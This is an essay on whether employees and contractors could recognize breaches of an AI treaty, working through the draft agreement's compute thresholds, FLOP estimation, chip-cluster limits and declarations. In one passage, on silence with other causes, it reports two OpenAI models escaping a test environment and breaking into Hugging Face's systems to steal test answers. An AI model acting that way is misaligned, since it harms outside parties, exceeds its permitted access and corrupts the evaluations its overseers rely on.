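# Insiders who see parts of an AI treaty breach without recognizing it

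## What an AI treaty would require, and what it takes to notice a breach

An AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on how the companies and laboratories under their jurisdiction develop artificial intelligence. Rival states are unlikely to accept such limits without a way to check compliance, so proposals usually include a plan for verification. An international body or another state, called the verifier, checks that the inspected party, meaning a state and its companies, keeps to the terms. Verifiers can use satellites, inspectors and monitoring devices, and they can also get information from insiders. An insider is anyone whose work gives access to facts about AI development, including AI developers' researchers and technicians, contractors, and the staff of firms that supply data center space, chips, power or cooling.

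Insiders can report a breach only if they recognize it, and to most of them a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one, with the same chips and software. The difference may be a total that no employee sees, or a form that another department never filed. Legibility means how readily one person can recognize a breach from what they see in their own job.

### Agreements and proposals in late 2026

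As of early December 2026, no international agreement limiting the training of AI systems is in force. In September, the United States and China held what Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes as their first AI dialogue. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, and Trump objected that rules might hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve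 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding puts no limit on training. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In September, Trump and six US AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Because the accord is between a president and companies in his own country, it gives other states nothing to verify.

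Pressure for something stronger has come largely from within the industry. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, which is why there is interest in a neutral party that could confirm that everyone had slowed. IFP, a US policy institute, has since recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

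Anthropic's chief executive, who signed the statement, went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the design of their successors entirely, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Although the plan is for domestic law, it would still create more insiders, since the embedded evaluators would have access much like an employee's.

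### The terms of a written draft

To tell from a log file whether a treaty has been breached, an engineer needs rules with defined terms, which a call to pace frontier AI development doesn't provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out such rules article by article, with a commentary. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to make it safe. Their draft agreement would halt progress toward it, potentially for decades. The United States and China have announced no such agreement, and the team concedes that the political will for one does not exist. The draft is useful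 for studying whether insiders could recognize a breach because it contains twenty definitions and sets numerical limits. The team describes the numbers as guesses and leaves much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write.

The limits concern training. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run adjusts them until the model performs well. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips. The usual measure of a run's size is its number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). This depends on the number of chips, their speed, the running time and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a duty or ban applies. Arms control has used numerical caps before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet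 Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

Scher and colleagues set two main thresholds for training runs. A state has no duties for runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Training may begin only after US and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. The state must prohibit runs above 10²⁴. Post-training, which is further training of a finished model, has its own ceiling of 10²³. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

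Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the number of operations used in training. A breach of that limit may therefore not look dangerous to insiders. The illegal run may produce a model that fails half its tests, even as inspectors approve other runs that produce alarming ones.

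A declaration is what the inspected party tells the verifier about its chips, sites, training runs or tests. Treaties have long used declarations. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the International Atomic Energy Agency today monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A carve-out is an exception that permits an otherwise forbidden activity. The draft allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, among other things, and some may permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

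The draft begins with a general promise not to build superintelligence (Article I), followed by the definitions (II) and the institutions (III). The institutions are an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates verification and keeps the technical rules up to date. Article IV sets the training limits. Article V requires states to move every large group of chips into declared facilities. A group is large if its computing capacity exceeds that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents), which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Article VIII restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification. Article X covers whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a suspected site is inspected at another party's request. Articles XI and XII cover disputes and the action that other states may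 take against a persistent violator.

### What the verifier has to establish

A verifier's job is much the same whatever the treaty's exact limits. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and the literature, the verifier must establish both that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

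For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced the way the inspected party claims, and then that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it has to account for all the work done in known data centers and rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

An insider could help with any of these, but what they see is evidence of a breach only when compared with the declaration. Someone who knows how large a run was also needs to know how large the company said it would be. Someone who services a hidden data center knows that it exists, but may not know that it is missing from the declaration.

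Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which, fully built, could verify compliance independently. One consists of security features inside the chips. Two use equipment attached from outside: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The hardware layers could eventually become more exact than those that depend on people, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent them until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so if governments concluded a treaty soon, much of the early verification would depend on people.

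Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Accomplices know about the breach, but a large project may have a few of them and several hundred people who are simply doing their jobs. The loyalty of those several hundred does not affect whether the breach is reported until one of them realizes that something is wrong.

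The number of potential witnesses also varies with the rule. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months, which require a sizeable workforce. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about a week, and a handful of people could do that.

### Four things an insider needs

To recognize a breach, an insider has to

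1. see a relevant fact, such as the size of a run or the presence of chips in a building;
2. know the rule that the fact bears on;
3. know what the inspected party declared;
4. know that no carve-out applies.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP at a declared site and nobody reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, which breaches Article IV. An engineer at the site keeps the machines running.

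In the simplest case, she lacks the information she would need to recognize a breach. Her screens show temperatures, failed chips and job numbers, but not how large the job is, or even whether it is training a model or running a finished one.

Suppose an insider can see a training run's total compute on a dashboard. She has heard that the treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and she is reassured to see that this one is well below that. But she has never heard that runs must be reported starting at 10²² FLOP. Knowing only half the rule is worse here than knowing none of it, because she might otherwise have asked whether the treaty applied to the run.

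Even if she knows the whole rule, she does not know what the company filed. Reports pass through lawyers and officials she has never met. She has seen inspectors in the building, as one would at any declared site, so she reasonably assumes the paperwork is in order.

Finally, a friend in the legal department tells her that no report went out. She asks her manager, who says that the model will read medical scans and that medical work has an exception. The draft does let the technical body authorize exceptions for medical technology. The body authorized none for this project, but she cannot check that, and she drops the subject.

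The four items don't matter equally for every rule. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal whatever the company declared, unless a carve-out covers it, so an insider who sees one mostly doesn't need the third item. She also doesn't need to know the motive, because Scher and colleagues' proposal counts unauthorized development beyond the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. However, the head of the technical body may change the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change holds for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. What an insider learned in a training course last month may therefore be out of date.

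Gaps in knowledge can also cause false alarms. An engineer who knows the fact and the rule but not the exception may report a lawful run in good faith. The verifier can better judge whether an exception applies, because it holds the declarations and the list of exceptions. An insider's report can therefore be useful even when the insider cannot tell what the reported fact means, but something has to prompt them to report it. That prompt might be an indicator, which is an observable fact that is more likely if a breach is under way than if it is not.

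Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of meeting each of the four conditions for recognizing a breach, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of recognizing it is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If 40% of those who recognize a breach would report it, the chance of a report is 2.5%. Legal protection that doubled this willingness to 80% would raise the chance of a report to 5%. Leaving willingness at 40% and raising the chances for the rule and the declaration from 50% to 90% would raise it to about 8%. These inputs are invented, and real ones would differ from job to job, but because the chances multiply, a program that only increases willingness to report would produce few reports where recognition is rare.

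### Silence with other causes

A verifier cannot tell a breach that nobody recognized from one that somebody recognized and kept quiet about, because neither produces a report. But the two problems need very different remedies. People who stay silent out of fear need protection from retaliation, and those who stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or country need a reason to put the agreement first. Telling either group more about FLOP thresholds would not help, because they already recognize the breach. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is some evidence that many AI employees would sympathize with a verifier's aims. It is weak evidence that they would report their employers, because signing a public letter alongside their chief executive carries little of the risk of reporting.

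Other breaches have no witness. A run may start automatically on machines whose logs nobody reads, and such cases may become more common as AI systems take over work from employees who might have noticed a breach. By June 2026, as Nolan notes, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote most of the new code it adopted. These breaches have to be caught by the hardware layers or by someone whose job is to read the logs.

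It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. No treaty was involved, but the event was serious and originated inside OpenAI. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If an OpenAI employee noticed odd traffic in the meantime and thought nothing of it, that was a failure of recognition. A better briefing might have helped in that case, but it could not have helped if nobody had looked at the traffic.

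## Judging a compute limit from one job

The compute limit in Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies to the total number of operations in a training run. Some companies may show that total on a dashboard. At others, someone has to calculate it from figures that different employees usually hold.

### The limits and the counting rule

The draft's three limits are 10²² FLOP for reporting and approval, 10²³ for post-training and 10²⁴ for any training run. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, which is the long first run; fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized data; and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A large hyperparameter search, in which engineers train many trial models to find good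 settings, also counts. Inference, which means running a finished model, does not count. An employee who uses the word "training" only for pre-training could work on a regulated run for weeks without knowing that it is regulated.

The count also depends on the number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, which are less exact. Developers have commonly trained in 16-bit formats, but the 8-bit format FP8 roughly doubles the speed of an H100. Scher and colleagues count the operations actually done, whatever their format, or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so an FP8 operation counts in full. An engineer who habitually converts everything to 16-bit terms would count it as half an operation and could mistake an illegal run for a legal one.

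### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, describes two methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilization. Technicians know how many chips are in their building. Whoever runs the job scheduler knows how many of them a job uses and for how long. The purchasing department knows the chip model, but the peak speed also depends on the number format, which the training engineers choose. Performance engineers measure utilization, and few other people have a reason to look it up.

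The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from the two passes each token makes through the network. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The number format is not in the formula because it affects how fast a chip performs the operations, not how many operations training takes.

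The researchers who design a model know its number of parameters, P. The number of training tokens, D, is easier to get wrong because it counts repetitions. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a language model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone on the data team who knew the size of the dataset but not the number of repetitions would calculate about 10²¹ FLOP, which is too small even to need reporting under the draft.

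*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists among the advantages of compute limits that developers can estimate training compute in advance and that outsiders, such as cloud providers, can verify it. A company can certainly make the estimate by pooling what its staff know, but an employee who knows only two of the four hardware factors can't.

### A thousand chips for two weeks

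Take a cluster of 1,000 H100s that trains one new model for 14 days, or about 1.21 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and about twice that in FP8. If the engineers use FP8 and reach 50% utilization, the total is

1,000 × (1.21 × 10⁶) × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is over the limit. If they use a 16-bit format and reach 40%, it is

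1,000 × (1.21 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is legal as long as the state reported the run and inspectors approved it. A technician who sees only the chips and the days cannot tell these cases apart.

Knowing the number format would help a good deal. In 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would need about 84% utilization to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, well above the 50% that Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic" for FP8. A technician who learned that the run was in 16-bit could stop worrying about the ban. In FP8, the run becomes illegal at about 42% utilization, so she would also need to know the utilization to within a few percentage points.

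Regulators can have the same trouble. The Commission estimated the training compute of a one-billion-parameter language model from its model card, a public description that listed 370,000 H100-hours, slightly more than the cluster in this example uses. Assuming the chip's 16-bit peak speed and 50% utilization, the Commission arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Had it assumed FP8 at the same utilization, the estimate would have doubled to 1.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission's estimate also shows that training a small model can take a lot of compute.

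The table gives the time that 1,000 H100s need to reach each of the draft's limits under the two sets of assumptions.

| Limit | FP8, 50% utilization | 16-bit, 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (report and approval) | 2.8 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on post-training) | 28 hours | 70 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on any training) | 11.7 days | 29 days |

### Parameters, tokens and older models

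A researcher who never enters the data center can use the other formula. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit. With 2 trillion tokens, the total is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit. The researcher who chose the model's size may know the exact parameter count but have heard only that the dataset has between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, which is too imprecise to show whether the training run exceeds the limit.

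The plan can also change during the run. Total compute passes 10²⁴ at about 2.38 trillion tokens, so a run that inspectors approved at 2 trillion becomes illegal if the team adds a fifth more data because the model is still improving. The job looks no different on the day it passes the limit. Article IV requires the state to report changes to the training procedure, but the people who extend the run may not be the ones who deal with inspectors.

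The limit is ten times lower for models that already exist. Under the draft, any training of a model created before the agreement took effect counts as post-training and must stay below 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could prevent large modifications. The thousand-chip cluster reaches 10²³ FLOP in about 28 hours in FP8 at 50% utilization. An engineer who knows the 10²⁴ limit, and correctly calculates that her cluster would take more than eleven days to reach it, would see nothing wrong with a three-day job. To recognize the breach, she has to know that the job started from an old model.

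The draft is less clear about new models. Its definition of post-training includes any training run that follows a model's pre-training, so the 10²³ FLOP ceiling would apply to new models too. According to the commentary, however, the ceiling is meant for models older than the agreement. If a company legally pre-trains a new model and then gives it 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, that is a breach under the articles but apparently not under the commentary. An insider could read the whole document carefully and still not know whether to report it.

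### Which operations count

People with the same facts can arrive at different totals if they disagree about what to include, which the EU, California and New York have each had to decide for their own laws. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose, having first proposed 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both start at 10²⁶. Developers may lawfully exceed any of these thresholds, but they then have duties such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework. A California engineer who remembers 10²⁶ from a compliance course and assumes the draft's ban starts there would be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

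California and New York both add successive runs together. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total under California's SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar rule in New York. The draft's definitions and its Article IV contain no rule for adding runs. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then runs three rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each run is within its own limit, but the total by California's method is 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

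Small runs leave a wider gap because those below 10²² FLOP need no report. A company could put an old model through a hundred rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, nine times the post-training ceiling in total, without filing anything. Negotiators could close this gap in an annex by counting all of a model's training together. An employee who worked on the last round would then need the history of the other ninety-nine to recognize a breach.

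A treaty may also need a separate, lower compute limit for post-training, in addition to a cumulative limit. The research institute Epoch AI argues that training a model to reason improves it far more per operation than pre-training does, at least at the scale of OpenAI's early reasoning models. It estimates that the reasoning training of o1-high probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. If a treaty set both limits, insiders would have to keep track of both.

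Under the EU's relative test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling. The draft's fixed number is easier to apply from inside one company, because engineers who modify a model often don't know how much compute its original developer used.

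Rules also differ on whether abandoned runs count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the law applies to developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its threshold, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reads it the same way. A developer that starts such a run and abandons it therefore appears to be covered. In the EU, providers may leave out compute from an abandoned run if it only taught their researchers something, but they must count it if a later model starts from the run's parameters.

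In the draft, the duty to report arises before training and depends on estimated compute, while the ban depends on the compute actually used. If a company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stops at 8 × 10²³, an employee who saw the plan would think the run broke the ban, but one who saw the final log would think it didn't. Hyperparameter searches are also hard to judge. Scher and colleagues list a large search as a training run, which suggests that its trials count together, but an engineer may see only one trial.

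Whether a run is legal can depend on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, counts toward the limit. The Commission requires developers to count this compute, including compute used for samples they discarded, unless the data are public. Suppose that 300 billion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2 trillion training tokens are synthetic, that a model of the same size generated them, and that the team kept one in ten. Generating text takes only the forward pass, so generating all 3 trillion tokens took 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting this raises the total from 8.4 × 10²³ to 1.26 × 10²⁴. But the generation probably isn't training under the draft's definition, because it adjusts no parameters, so the run would stay legal. Staff on the machines that generated the text would have seen only inference.

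The result can also depend on whether recomputation counts. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Doing this throughout adds about one forward pass and changes the six in the formula to an eight. The Commission leaves this recomputation out. Scher and colleagues count the operations done and make no exception for it, so on a literal reading the same 2-trillion-token run would come to 1.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

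Mixture-of-experts models cause more trouble for the shortcut formula than for the law. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the parameters a token doesn't use add no computation. The Commission therefore offers the formula only for some dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 3 trillion tokens. An employee who multiplies by the 400 billion in the company's announcement gets 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and may report a serious breach. The correct figure, using the 50 billion, is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal with approval.

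New York's original RAISE Act included a cost test that more staff could have applied than a limit on operations. The act covered models that passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped the cost test and the distillation provision. Cost is a poor measure of operations because chip prices vary, but people in finance departments see invoices and almost never see an operation count.

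### Outside estimates of Claude's training compute

Specialists who follow AI companies closely have recently misjudged how much compute models took to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the same thing that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which is why AI companies usually keep such figures secret.

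Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, has explained where the error may have come from. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov considered which assumptions would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that. Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained in a 16-bit format instead of FP8, that utilization was lower than assumed, and that each token used about 450 billion parameters instead of 650 billion. Nesov also lowered the assumed number of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. By the formula, the old assumptions give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the new ones about 7 × 10²⁵, although no single input changed by as much as a factor of three.

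This is indirect evidence about insiders, because Nesov was working largely from prices and hardware trends, and an Anthropic engineer would have known several of the inputs. But a data center technician would have had to guess the number format, the utilization and the size of the model, as Nesov did. Kaplan's statement is also about most models, and Nesov thinks the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶. Still, the case shows that someone can understand the method thoroughly and be off by a factor of four when the inputs are guesses. The errors here were overestimates, which would produce false alarms if employees made them under a treaty.

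The number format may soon matter more when estimating a job's total compute. Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips run about 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit, while older chips ran twice as fast. If an insider knows the number of chips and days but not the format, the range of possible compute totals would more than double.

Employees also can't tell from a model's capabilities whether its training exceeded the compute limit, because a striking improvement may come from a modest amount of extra training or from a better method. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning.

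### Whether a rough estimate is enough

The limits are powers of ten, and staff can recognize a run that is far over the limit without knowing its number format or utilization. If utilization is anywhere from 30% to 60% and the format is either FP8 or 16-bit, the possible totals for a given number of H100s and days differ by a factor of four. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10 to 39 days, and ten thousand would reach it in one to four days. Anyone who sees ten thousand H100s train a single model for a month can therefore be confident that the run is over the limit and that only a carve-out could make it legal.

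Rough estimates work even better for the reporting limit, which a thousand H100s pass within ten hours on any of these assumptions. A technician who sees them train one model for a full day knows that the state had to report the run, but she can't tell from the arithmetic whether it did.

Missing a breach close to the limit also does relatively little harm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company that secretly doubles its permitted compute gains about as much as it would from seven or eight months of algorithmic progress. That matters under a treaty that also restricts research, but it is far less than the gain from a run a hundred times over the limit. And no training could teach staff to tell exactly whether a run near the limit exceeds it, since the Commission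 accepts errors of up to 30% in developers' own estimates. With that margin, a run reported at 8 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁴.

The reply assumes, though, that people's rough estimates are close to correct. The data worker who left out the repetitions was wrong by a factor of 164, and the employee who counted every expert was wrong by a factor of eight. Someone who sees only one of the five buildings used for a run will underestimate its size by a factor of five and have no reason to suspect the error. A company that wants to cheat can also choose a run size that looks ordinary. A thousand chips for three weeks falls inside the uncertain range, and if staff reported every such run, they would often be reporting lawful work.

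For a run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, even an exact compute total may not be enough to tell whether the run is legal. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP is illegal if it modifies a model from before the agreement, but legal with approval if it trains a new model from scratch.

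## Judging declarations, chip limits and research bans from one job

An engineer who works out the exact size of a training run still doesn't know whether anyone reported it. Staff have the same problem with several other rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because whether someone has broken them depends on what a state wrote in a confidential document, on what else is in the building, or on how much a research result will matter in a few years.

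### Declarations

Article V requires each state to give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its large chip clusters, including the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The first register is due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and updates are due at least every 90 days. The state must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Article IV also requires the state to report each training run above 10²² FLOP in advance.

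Suppose a driver delivers eight servers holding 64 H100s to a data center. The delivery is lawful if the state gave notice and the technical body approved, and otherwise it is probably a breach. The driver sees the same crates either way. Seeing an inspector at the loading dock would suggest the delivery is lawful, but an inspector's absence is little evidence of a breach, because the draft only gives inspectors the opportunity to watch a transfer. Even a driver who learned that no notice went out couldn't be sure of a breach, because a state may move chips in an emergency and notify the technical body afterwards.

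False entries are easier to recognize than omissions. If a hall contains 60 servers and the register lists 40, anyone who has walked through the hall and read that entry can see the contradiction. Whoever wrote the entry may well know it is wrong, too.

Now suppose the register leaves out the hall, but every line in it is true. To establish the breach, an employee would need the whole register and would have to rule out that the hall is listed under another address or a subsidiary's name. The clerk who compiles the register from the records she receives may also be innocent. She can check every line, find them all correct, and never learn that the hall exists.

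Omissions are even harder to judge because the register is only updated periodically. A two-month-old register can lawfully lack chips that arrived last month. An employee who obtained a full copy and couldn't find the 64 chips in it would also have to know whether the technical body had approved a transfer since the last update.

The report on a training run is easier to check from inside because it involves more people on site. The engineers who supply its training code know which version they handed over. If the run uses a different version, they can see that something is wrong, unless the differences are among any small modifications the technical body approved in advance. The inspectors' approval is in writing, so somebody at the facility should have it. An engineer can ask to see it, which is a much smaller step than asking to see the national chip register.

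### Chip limits

A chip limit depends mostly on things that people can count. The draft calls any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents a covered chip cluster, and every such cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility. A set can exceed the limit in either of two ways:

- its combined speed is above 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 16 times the speed of an H100;
- its combined memory is above 1,280 gigabytes, which is 16 times the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

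Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same jobs. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so the bandwidth test by itself doesn't cover home computers.

The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as one example of a covered cluster. Together they have 24 chips, with a speed of 23,736 trillion operations per second and 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so they are 50% over the limit on both speed and memory. Two such servers may stay outside a declared facility because they have exactly 16 chips, and only a set of more than 16 counts. Adding the third server makes the other two part of a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them.

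The definition of a covered cluster doesn't mention ownership. If a university's physics, biology and computer science departments each keep one eight-chip server in a shared building, the building holds a covered cluster, but each department's technician sees only half the limit. The building manager could find all three servers but has no reason to know what an H100-equivalent is. Such cases would not be rare, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

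People who count chips correctly can still overlook the memory limit. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory. Two eight-chip H200 servers are exactly at the speed limit, but their 2,256 gigabytes put them far over the memory limit. A technician who had read only Article V would miss this, because that article describes the limit in terms of capacity and leaves memory to the definitions. The companion version of the definitions, Article II on the *If Anyone Builds It* book website, also opens this definition with computing capacity alone.

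Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent illicit distributed training, in which someone spreads one training run over many small sets of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that sets of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and that verifiers might therefore need to monitor even fairly small data centers.

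Article V treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could write chips off, repair them and use them without being monitored. For the same reason, the draft's appendix on locating chips suggests that governments buy up broken chips and monitor the repair trade. An office that runs two eight-chip servers and keeps four failed H100s in a cupboard therefore has 20 chips and is over the limit. If a technician throws the four away, that is another breach, since nobody may destroy AI chips without oversight. Stripping them for spare parts also needs permission, though the technician would see all of this as tidying up.

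The owner's purpose can also matter near the limit. Small sets of chips may stay outside declared facilities only if their owners don't rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, and no one may break up a cluster to escape the rule. A company that moves one of its three servers across town because it needs the room has probably done nothing wrong. If it moves the server to get down to the permitted 16 chips, it has broken the agreement. The people who carry the server can't tell which reason the company had.

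Most of these difficulties disappear when a cluster is far above the limit. Electricians and installers can see that a building holds hundreds of AI servers. Declared sites have continuous verification, which may include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, so workers who find none of this have good reason to suspect that the site is undeclared. Their reports would also help find clusters too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents and don't count on them at all for clusters of 100. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16.

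### Research bans

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research, including better ways of making AI chips, designs for faster or more efficient chips, and training methods that would work across scattered sites or evade the compute limits. An engineer working on any of these three usually knows it, because the project's subject determines whether the research is restricted.

The remaining kind is harder to recognize. It covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to get there. The draft doesn't define "significantly", and the word "would" means that anyone applying the test has to predict an improvement's effects.

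Suppose a team's new training method reaches the same performance with 30% less compute in tests on eight H100s. One researcher considers this insignificant because the saving is modest and may not hold at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones. Her colleague expects the saving to keep growing, because it was 20% on the smallest models and 30% on the largest. They disagree even though they have the same data and have both read the rule correctly.

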